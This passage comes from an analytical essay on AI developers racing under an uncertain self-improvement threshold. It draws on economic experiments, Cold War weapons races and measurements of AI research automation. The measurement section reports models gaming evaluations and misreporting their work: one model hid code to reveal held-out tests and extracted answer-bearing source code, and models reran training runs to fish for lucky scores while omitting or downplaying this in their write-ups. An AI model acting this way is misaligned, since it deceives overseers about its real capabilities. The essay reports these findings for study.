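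The precise warning placed the threshold within 10 percent of the midpoint of its range. Barrett and Dannenberg's range of 140 to 160 was proportionally narrower, within 7 percent of its midpoint, yet cooperation collapsed there. The two results are consistent when we compare the value of contributing one more unit with its cost. Suppose a group in the Australian game has given $120 and each player has $20 left. With a range $24 wide, another dollar lowers the chance of losing $18 by 1/24, which is worth $0.75. Giving that dollar costs the player only about $0.55 on average, because there is an even chance that the group will miss the threshold and the player would lose 90 percent of it anyway. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, an extra chip also reduced a player's expected loss by €0.75, but it cost €0.95 whatever happened. If the range in the Australian game were $84 to $156, the extra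 dollar would reduce the expected loss by only $0.25.

Restraint is therefore easier for people if a disaster would wipe out their gains from racing. An AI company that expected to lose everything if it crossed a disaster threshold might respond to a fairly vague warning. A company that expected to keep its profits while others bore the damage would need a more precise warning, or might not respond at all.

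Even the well-warned groups aimed for only about $120, the middle of the range, which left an even chance of failure. Another $2 from each player would have brought the total to $132 and removed the danger, but only two of the ten groups contributed that much. People seem to have treated the best estimate of the threshold as if it were exact.

Hurlstone and colleagues also describe a 2011 experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups with a known final threshold had to reach an intermediate one halfway through. Contributions rose towards the halfway point, dropped after it and then rose again, and slightly more groups reached the final threshold than in a game without the intermediate one. Nearer, visible goals can thus make a hidden danger more manageable, although that experiment did not hide the final threshold.

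### When the threshold turns out to be closer

Warnings may also reveal that the danger is nearer than people thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a 2026 experiment with 750 adults recruited online, whose average age was 40. They played in groups of five, with 25 groups in each of six versions of the game. Each player had 40 tokens worth £0.50 apiece and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. As before, players in a group that missed the threshold lost 90 percent of what they had left.

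Some groups started out knowing only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens. After five rounds, they learned that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. This raised the average requirement from 100 tokens to 150. In an AI race, a similar change would mean that developers had less room to advance than they had believed.

| Threshold at the start | Threshold after round 5 | Groups that gave at least 150 tokens |
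|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 16 of 25 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 to 200 | 7 of 25 |
| 50 to 150 | 135 to 165 | 7 of 25 |
| 50 to 150 | 145 to 155 | 9 of 25 |

Both warnings led groups to contribute much more in the second half. Every group that received the precise warning passed the old average of 100 tokens, compared with 20 of the 25 that started with the same range and received no warning. But the warned groups were not significantly more likely to reach 150 than groups that had faced a threshold of 100 to 200 from the beginning.

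Much of this failure came from how little room the groups had to catch up after the warning. They had already given close to 60 tokens, the best total for them under the original range, and needed about 90 more to reach 150. Five players giving the maximum of 4 tokens per round could contribute only 100 in the last five rounds, so almost everyone had to give the maximum almost every time.

A developer can slow down faster than these players could raise their contributions, since it can in principle stop training a model. It may still run out of time if people take months to agree on what the warning means, or if the precise evidence only appears close to the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg make the same point about the climate, where warning signs may come too late, be false or never appear.

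Knowing the threshold didn't guarantee success either. Nine groups that knew from the start that they needed exactly 150 tokens failed, while all 25 that needed exactly 100 succeeded. Reaching 150 requires 30 tokens from each player, which leaves each with 10, compared with 4 for a player who gives nothing and accepts the loss. Reaching 100 leaves each player with 20, so players gain much more by cooperating. If stopping short of a disaster threshold meant giving up most of the value of AI, developers might not stop even if they knew exactly where the threshold was.

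Proposals and pledges made at the start of the game predicted little about what groups eventually gave. Those made after round five were much better predictors in most versions. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore suggest that governments should renew their commitments whenever the evidence about a threshold changes. The same would apply to a safety promise an AI company made when it thought self-improvement was decades away.

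### What people do in a race for a prize

Economists have studied the incentive to get ahead of others, which the contribution games lacked, in experiments based on patent races. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 people in Montreal played 470 races in pairs. The first player to collect 16 points of knowledge won 20 units of experimental money, worth 5 Canadian dollars, and players who tied split the prize.

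In each round, both players chose at the same time whether to invest 0, 1 or 2 points, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units. If both invested something, each gained an extra point from the other's work. Each player could see the other's position and the finishing line, and progress involved no luck. Some races began level, and in others one player had a head start of 2 or 4 points. The player in last place started at 0 in long races and at 8 in short ones.

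In equilibrium, players who are level both invest the maximum. A player who falls at least two points behind gives up, and the leader continues at the low rate of 1. If the gap is one point, both choose at random between a high investment and a lower one. The table compares these predictions with the average investment per round.

| Position at the start of a round | Prediction | Actual, long races | Actual, short races |
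|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1 with a lead of two or more | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0 when two or more behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

As predicted, players who were level invested the most and laggards the least. But laggards invested far more than they should have, and leaders did not relax as much as they could have. The comparison with the predictions is rough, because the averages include rounds with a gap of one point. The predictions of 2 and 0 are also the highest and lowest choices available, so any mistake by a level player would lower the average and any mistake by a player far behind would raise it.

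The laggards kept competing even though players who started with a small lead won about 95 percent of the time. This is a reason to doubt that a clear leader in AI could count on its rivals to drop out, which would let it slow down safely.

Laggards also seemed to respond to help from the leader. After rounds in which both players gained an extra point, laggards invested about one point more than after other rounds. Some of this increase is habit, since the extra point appeared only if the laggard had already been investing. The result is still consistent with Choi's argument that a rival's progress can encourage a follower, though here the leader's progress helped by passing on knowledge rather than by showing that the goal was possible.

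In equilibrium, two players who start a long race level would earn 10.4 units between them, out of a possible 16.8. In a short race, they would earn 15.2 out of a possible 18.4. As the theory predicts, the players in the experiment wasted more money in level races than in uneven ones, and more in long races than in short ones. But they also wasted money in uneven races, where the theory predicts no waste because the player who is behind should quit immediately.

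Zizzo's test of the Harris and Vickers model, in which luck affects progress, gave the theory less support. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008) studied races with luck, several prizes and no fixed end in *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*. In their theory, small changes in the conditions decide whether rivals keep competing or one becomes entrenched as leader. Players in the experiment reacted much less to such changes. Most races moved towards an entrenched leader, and investment was highest when rivals were close. This pattern fitted a model in which people usually choose better options but make mistakes, especially when a mistake lowers their payoff only slightly. Explaining it did not require assuming that players had any special desire to beat each other.

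A wider review of many kinds of contest, by the economist Roman Sheremeta, reaches a similar conclusion. People spend more than the equilibrium amount, but they mostly respond to changes in the direction that theory predicts, and players who are behind do become discouraged. Equilibrium spending in a race is already more than the racers would choose together, and players in the laboratory spend even more than that. This strengthens the case that AI developers would overspend, but it doesn't show that uncertainty about the threshold would be the reason, because Kassab and Xie's players overspent although they could see the finishing line.

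Agreements to hold back may also weaken towards the end of a race. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which two racers could choose to cooperate on research. Players who started level cooperated more often than players who did not, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finishing line. If the line had been hidden, they would not have known when to stop, so they might have cooperated for longer or stopped earlier.

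### Advancing too far

People may treat contributing too little differently from advancing too far, even though the two are formally equivalent. A player in a contribution game causes the loss by keeping money, whereas a developer would cause it by taking another step. Older experiments on shared resources are closer to the developer's situation. Each player requests an amount from a common pool of unknown size, and if the total requested exceeds the pool, everybody gets nothing.

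According to the review of these experiments in Barrett and Dannenberg's paper, players who were less certain about the size of the pool guessed that it was larger, asked for more, and expected others to do the same. Researchers have suggested optimism as a cause, along with a tendency to assume that a more variable quantity is also larger on average. The effect appeared only when uncertainty increased greatly, and the players usually could not communicate. Still, both these experiments and the contribution games suggest that people tend to cross a threshold when they don't know where it is, even when nobody gains by being ahead.

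The stakes were tiny compared with those of an AI race. A Magdeburg student could lose €15, and a player in Montreal could win 5 dollars. Larger stakes would probably make people calculate more carefully, but under Barrett and Dannenberg's theory this would make matters worse beyond the dividing line, because contributions there came from people who gave more than self-interest required. Most of the players were students, though the adults in the 2026 experiment also did worse when a demanding threshold was uncertain. The experiments cannot show how much it matters that executives answer to shareholders and have time to consult experts.

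The players also all received the same honest information from a source they trusted, whereas AI developers may get their warnings from a competitor or from a company that is raising money. None of the contribution games let players learn from uneventful progress, because the experimenters compared the total with the threshold only after the last decision. The games therefore cannot show whether racers facing a rising hazard would recognise that caution had become more urgent.

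The most important omission is a game that combines a prize for getting ahead with a hidden disaster. The formula for the dividing line gives some idea of the prize's effect. Suppose Barrett and Dannenberg had paid players a bonus of €1 for every expensive chip they kept, whether or not the group escaped the loss, to represent the market share that a firm gains when it doesn't slow down. The net cost of contributing a chip would rise from €0.95 to €1.95, and the widest range that supports cooperation would shrink from 15.8 chips to 7.7. Groups facing a threshold of 145 to 155 all had at least some chance of safety in the real experiment, but their 10-chip range would then be too wide to support cooperation.

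## Two Cold War races run under uncertainty

The United States and the Soviet Union raced for weapons on which each thought its survival might depend, whereas players in a laboratory risk a few dollars. When the American government decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb in 1950, nobody knew whether anyone could build one. In the missile race of 1957 to 1961, both governments knew that intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) worked, but American leaders did not know how many the Soviet Union had. Neither race had a self-improvement threshold, because neither weapon could design its successor, but both show how governments responded to evidence about feasibility and about a rival's position.

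### A crash programme for a bomb that might not work

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The US Atomic Energy Commission then asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. This weapon, which American scientists called the Super, would use an atomic bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, to ignite the fusion of hydrogen nuclei. In October the committee unanimously advised against the effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

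The committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. But it thought only a full test could show whether a design worked, and it warned that many tests might be needed to establish that no design would work. It expected theoretical studies to help but did not think they could be decisive.

The committee's main objection was to the Super itself, which would have hundreds of times the power of an atomic bomb and no upper limit. Six members wanted an unconditional commitment not to build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge, and thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test without inspectors. All eight thought American atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviet Union built a Super anyway, so in terms of the race models, they expected losing the race to do little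 harm.

The physicist Herbert York writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the bomb's supporters believed a country without it would become a second-class power or have to surrender. Anyone who believed this had reason to start the project even if it would probably fail. On 31 January 1950, President Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead. According to participants, he asked whether the Russians could build one, was told they could, and concluded that he had no choice.

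The United States had no workable design for a hydrogen bomb in 1950. That August, scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory reported in *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) that they still could not say whether any such bomb was feasible or made economic sense. Calculations that year suggested that the existing design needed far more tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, than its supporters had hoped, and that the reaction would probably die out. Early in 1951, Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a different design, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate container of fusion fuel. Oppenheimer and other opponents then largely dropped their technical objections.

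| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1949 | First Soviet atomic test |
| October 1949 | Advisers oppose an all-out effort |
| January 1950 | Truman orders work to go ahead |
| Early 1951 | Ulam and Teller find a workable design |
| November 1952 | First American test of the new design, about 10 megatons, with a device too bulky to use as a weapon |
| August 1953 | First Soviet test with a fusion component, about 0.4 megatons, using a more limited design |
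| March 1954 | American test of a compact design, about 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | First Soviet test of a design like Ulam and Teller's, about 1.6 megatons |

In Malueg and Tsutsui's model, firms that become pessimistic about a project spend less on it. The American government did not cut its spending, because it feared a Soviet bomb more than wasting money. The bomb's feasibility also became clear suddenly. In late 1950 the evidence that it would work was weaker than when Truman made his decision, but a few months later most of the experts thought it would. A government that waited for confidence to build gradually would have had almost no warning.

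The committee had also underrated theory. Calculations discredited one design and supported another before anyone ran a full test. Researchers who say the self-improvement threshold can be found only by crossing it may be making a similar mistake.

### Whether the United States could have waited

York, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, looked back at the committee's advice a quarter-century later. Scientific American introduced his article by saying that the advice "appears now to have been basically correct".

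The dates support him. The United States took two years and nine months to get from Truman's decision to its first hydrogen bomb test. If it had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then taken just as long, it would have tested a hydrogen bomb in May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union tested its own. During those six months, it would still have had roughly ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. The Soviet bomb of 1953 would not have given Moscow much of an advantage either, since the United States had tested an ordinary atomic bomb of about 0.5 megatons the year before.

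This calculation uses a date that nobody could have known in 1949. The committee thought the odds of success within five years were better than even. If they were exactly even and the hazard rate was constant, a project would have had only a 32 percent chance of finishing within two years and nine months. That is a low estimate, but a late start could easily have left the Soviet Union with the only hydrogen bombs for several years. The work that Truman ordered may also have led to the breakthrough. York's conclusion therefore depends on the committee's claim that the atomic arsenal would have been enough in the meantime.

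Other critics doubt that American restraint would have influenced Moscow. Soviet scientists had begun work on fusion weapons before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design them, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have stopped Stalin, who would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness. This is strong evidence against the hope that the Soviet Union would have followed an American example, but York's case for waiting holds even if the Soviet Union went ahead at full speed.

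Sakharov's testimony also doesn't settle whether the two governments could have agreed not to test. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, argued in The New York Review of Books that they may have missed a great opportunity for arms control. Neither government asked the other about an alternative, and the American debate was secret and involved only a few people. Stalin might well have refused or cheated, but a test ban would have relied more on detection than on trust, and American aircraft did pick up debris from the 1953 test.

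Some writers have suggested that racing also helped the Soviet Union, because fallout from the 1952 test contained clues to the American design. Soviet weapons scientists denied learning anything useful from the fallout. But the test at least showed them that a very large fusion explosion was possible, the kind of encouragement Choi expected a rival's success to provide.

### Counting missiles that nobody could see

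The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In December the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate, *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They expected the Soviet Union to have its first 10 missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and thought it could have 500 two or three years after that.

They had very little evidence for the larger number. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a volume of CIA history, the historian Fred Kaplan traces it to an earlier false alarm. Air Force analysts had predicted 500 long-range Soviet bombers, partly because they thought the Soviet Union would need that many to destroy its American targets. When the bombers did not appear, the analysts applied the same number to missiles. In the next estimate, *Soviet Capabilities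 in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (August 1958), the agencies noted that they had chosen 100 and 500 arbitrarily to illustrate what Soviet industry could do, but politicians and the press treated such figures as forecasts.

Later estimates did forecast the number of missiles on launchers. The table shows how the figure for mid-1961 changed.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority | Army and Navy | Air Force |
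|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 140 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | "a few" | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | Agreed with majority | About 50 |
| Actual number | 4 | | |

In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the estimate of August 1960, the agencies acknowledged that they could not identify a single operational missile launch site away from the test range. They had the same evidence but interpreted this absence differently. Army intelligence objected that the other agencies were overestimating the Soviet force because they dismissed the negative evidence. The Air Force thought the search had missed the bases.

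Finding nothing is informative only if the search would probably have found something that was there. Suppose a large missile programme would have ten bases scattered at random, and an analyst starts out undecided between that programme and none. If photographs cover a tenth of the territory, they will miss all ten bases 35 percent of the time, so finding nothing lowers the probability of a large programme only from 50 to 26 percent. If they cover half, the chance of missing every base is about one in a thousand. Before the satellites, the American search was closer to the first case. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and their flights ended when Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960.

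Where evidence was lacking, interests influenced estimates of the Soviet missile force. A large Soviet force justified a large American one, most of which would belong to the Air Force. Kaplan describes how a manager at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, took inflated counts of Soviet missile tests to Senator Stuart Symington, a critic of President Eisenhower's defence policy. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so other analysts discounted their low figures. Those figures turned out to be the most accurate, so knowing who stood to gain from an estimate was not enough to tell whether it was right.

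The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error. In February 1959 he claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this a few months later. He hoped to gain influence from a lead he did not have, but his claim also gave his opponents an argument for building missiles.

Information was also unevenly distributed within the United States. Eisenhower, who knew about the U-2 photographs and the earlier mistake over bombers, was sceptical of the gap, but he kept the flights secret from Congress. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, stopped receiving the joint estimates after 1958, when the projections were near their peak. They thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 missiles, unaware that some agencies expected only 50.

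In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, drafted a briefing note that is now in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). He wrote that the evidence on deployment was so fragmentary that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them because the threat seemed too important to leave without an estimate. People who forecast the self-improvement threshold are under similar pressure to give numbers, and a number produced for planning can soon be mistaken for a finding.

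### What the satellites showed

The first successful photographic satellite mission, in August 1960, produced more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights over it combined. It found no missile bases, but the next successful mission, in December, photographed one at Plesetsk in the north. Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that the August mission narrowed the uncertainty, but that definitive proof came only in late 1961. Meanwhile Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that Khrushchev was bluffing.

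By September 1961, the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where bases were most likely. In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they listed only five confirmed or possible complexes and cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. They concluded that the first Soviet ICBM was powerful but too cumbersome to deploy widely, and that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller model. American analysts had seen successful tests and assumed that mass deployment would follow.

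The better evidence also improved their forecasts. They now expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. In 1960 the CIA had expected 400. The Air Force still dissented and predicted 250.

### Why the United States kept building

John F. Kennedy had campaigned for the presidency on the missile gap. Soon after taking office in 1961, he tripled the rate at which the United States built Polaris missile submarines and doubled its capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs. The revised estimate came too late to influence those decisions, although his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February that he saw no gap.

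Two days after the September estimate, McNamara sent Kennedy his *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961), so bad timing cannot explain what he requested. According to Smith's summary in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor*, McNamara asked for another 150 Minuteman missiles and six more Polaris submarines. He rejected a small force that could only deter an attack, because deterrence might fail and the United States would then need to strike military targets. He also rejected a force large enough for a full first strike. He later explained the build-up as a hedge, since the Soviet Union could still produce many missiles.

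The United States knew from satellites how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but not how many it should build itself. In November 1961, *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy* reported that the armed services thought McNamara's programme too small and several of Kennedy's own staff thought it too big. Two years later, in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson*, the budget director concluded from McNamara's own analysis that, under expected conditions and without any Minuteman missiles, American forces could inflict the destruction McNamara considered sufficient for deterrence. The United States nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Before Sputnik, Eisenhower had thought that between 20 and 40 long-range missiles would be enough.

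Better information may still have limited the build-up. The head of the Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and McNamara reduced the planned force from 1,200 to 1,000 despite the concerns that the country's most senior officer set out in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*. Refusing the services would have been harder if the Soviet Union had appeared to have hundreds of missiles. But a weak rival can also make superiority look attainable, because it has fewer missiles to destroy.

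American officials also used the new information against the Soviet Union. In October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described the American advantage. Khrushchev could no longer bluff about ICBMs, but he had plenty of shorter-range missiles, and in 1962 he secretly sent some to Cuba, within reach of the United States. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to correct the imbalance and how much he wanted to protect Cuba. If the imbalance was part of his motive, revealing that the Soviet Union was behind led it to take a dangerous risk, which can also happen in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

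### What two cases cannot settle

Both races went ahead, so they provide no evidence about weapons that governments chose not to pursue because the prospects looked too uncertain. They also had the same two participants. The American records are much fuller than the Soviet ones, which makes it easier to see how Washington misread Moscow than how Moscow misread Washington. The satellite evidence arrived amid a change of president and the Berlin crisis, so nobody can isolate its effect on the number of missiles.

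It may also be harder to tell how far along a rival is in an AI race. Satellites could later help verify arms-control agreements by photographing missile bases. A photograph of a data centre may show roughly how much computing power it has, but not whether the models inside are improving their successors.

The largest difference is in the consequences of being late. A country that tested its first hydrogen bomb six months after its rival still had a hydrogen bomb, and the rival's bomb did not speed up the design of the next one in the meantime. York's argument for waiting depends on this. But a government that waited for proof that another had crossed the self-improvement threshold might find the other pulling ahead too fast to catch.

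## Measurements of how far AI research is automated

Researchers measure how much AI models are improving their successors by testing AI systems on research tasks or by examining records of how AI companies work. Most of these measurements show research automation rising quickly, but none shows how far away the self-improvement threshold is.

### Task length

METR's time horizon is the best-known test. METR gives a model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR updated the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports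 that the best models can now do tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

If that rate continued, models would reach tasks of a full working year about 20 months later. But nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to run a laboratory's research, so the trend does not give a date for the threshold. A success rate of one half is also low for long projects. If a project had five week-long steps and a failure at any of them ruined it, a model with a one-week horizon would finish about 3 percent of such projects.

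The test becomes imprecise when models can do nearly all its tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. If horizons double every four months, the ends of that interval are about 15 months of progress apart. METR's older set had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. The November update added longer tasks, so the test can measure longer horizons until models can do nearly all of those tasks too.

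Cheating also complicates measurement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

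### Research without an answer key

Most automated tests give an AI a number to improve, and AI is very good at this. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how slow the original program was, so the comparison between models is more informative than the size of any one speedup.

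Inventing a method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models tried to match a training technique from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method made training much slower, and its score was 35 percent before Epoch adjusted for this. Sol also seems to have copied the useful part of its method from earlier work.

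Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up omitted its reruns. A laboratory that relied on such agents would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents save.

Epoch's test covers one invention, and it stops working once a model's training data includes the paper describing it. Before Epoch had finished its write-up, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both showed signs of having memorised the technique, so the test could not measure whether they would have invented it. Both still fell short of the original result, which suggests that carrying out an idea remains difficult even for a model that knows it.

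Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025 one of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored high enough for acceptance at a workshop. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that this is weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and because reviewers disagree a great deal. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half the accepted papers.

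Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then marked the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas, then discarded them after testing them on small or artificial data. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished early with more than half the model budget unspent. Their own automated reviews never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the human reviewers found later. The agents responded by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol, running on different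 software, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions.

This is the most direct evidence about the part of research that AI does worst, but it covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that their known position in the debate about self-improvement could influence how they do the research. Developers have since released stronger models, but in November Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on other open-ended work.

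Anthropic had reported a much better result in April, from agents working on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time. Anthropic calls this project open-ended too, because the agents designed every experiment. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always see whether an idea had worked, while those in the shadow evaluations had to judge this themselves. The improvement also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

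Researchers disagree about how much this weakness matters. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which its models do well, and that AI seldom advances through flashes of insight. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid gains on tasks with clear scores, such as making existing systems more efficient, but do not think these gains amount to broad self-improvement.

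### What the companies count

AI companies can observe research automation directly. The table gives the main figures that Anthropic published in June 2026 and OpenAI published in September.

| Company | Measure | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80%, from a few percent before February 2025 |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level |
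| Anthropic | Staff estimates of their own output, compared with having no AI | Median of 4 times, from 130 people |
| Anthropic | Success of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems | 76%, up 50 points in six months |
| OpenAI | Running time of AI agents | 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday |
| OpenAI | Successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours in which a person had to intervene | Over half |

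Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it takes up 40 percent of the week, and AI makes that part eight times faster but changes nothing else, the same work takes 65 percent as long as before, which makes the engineer about 1.5 times as productive.

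When code takes less work to write, people also use it for less valuable things. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would not have assigned an engineer to those errors for four years, so the fixes did not save it that much work. More code also needs more checking, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

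OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve. An agent that waits for an experiment to finish, or works all day and fails, adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. If OpenAI introduced a model that did the same jobs in half the time, the figure would fall by half. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than ever before, but they had much more computing power than a year earlier, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI agents.

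OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks in six categories. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the output. This may understate AI's influence on planning, because a decision about which experiment to run can take one sentence, while the program that runs it can take thousands of lines.

Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge whether Claude coding sessions succeeded, and OpenAI uses an automated classifier in the same way. If the judging model tends to accept work that looks finished but isn't, it will overrate agents that make the same mistake.

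### Why self-reports run high

Anthropic's staff estimated in March 2026 that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. To answer accurately, staff had to imagine doing their current job without tools they use every day, and leave out projects they took on only because AI made them easy. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Developers in METR's own research had struggled to answer similar questions accurately.

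An experiment can compare people who work with different tools, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for adapting an AI model run faster, and were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot didn't compare either model with working unaided, and because the task had a clear score, the result is weak evidence about tasks that call for judgement.

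An accurate estimate of how much faster people work would still overstate how much faster AI improves. Cotra (2026) gives two reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, better algorithms require experiments as well as labour. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the rate at which algorithms improve rises only with the square root of labour, so a fourfold gain in labour doubles it. Second, algorithms account for only part of AI progress, because developers also use more chips each year. Under Cotra's assumptions, algorithms contribute between a half and two thirds, so the staff's fourfold gain would make AI progress about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. The speedup would then shrink as ideas became harder to find.

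Cotra estimates that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as productive to keep overall progress at twice its old speed. Anthropic staff now informally report gains of about twelve times with the company's internal models. The similarity is weak evidence for either figure, because Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain and people tend to overestimate such gains.

### A test of research judgement

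Anthropic has also tried to measure whether Claude can choose a good next step. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher started on what turned out to be a detour. Claude models received the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another Claude, which had access to the session's outcome, rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5 better than what the researcher had done in 51 percent of cases, and the one from Mythos Preview better in 64 percent.

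Because these researchers were all about to make a mistake, a model could often win by suggesting almost anything else. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the models won only about 20 percent of the time. A model that won 64 percent of the first set of cases and 20 percent of the second would match the researchers overall only if about two thirds of their decisions were mistakes.

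The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either percentage alone, because both models faced the same moments. But there were only 129 moments, so each percentage is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction.

### The speed of progress

Another approach is to measure the output of research by how quickly a company's models improve, rather than counting inputs such as code and hours. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there for 11 weeks. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

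Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimates, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress in the 18 months before.

| Method | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |
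| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

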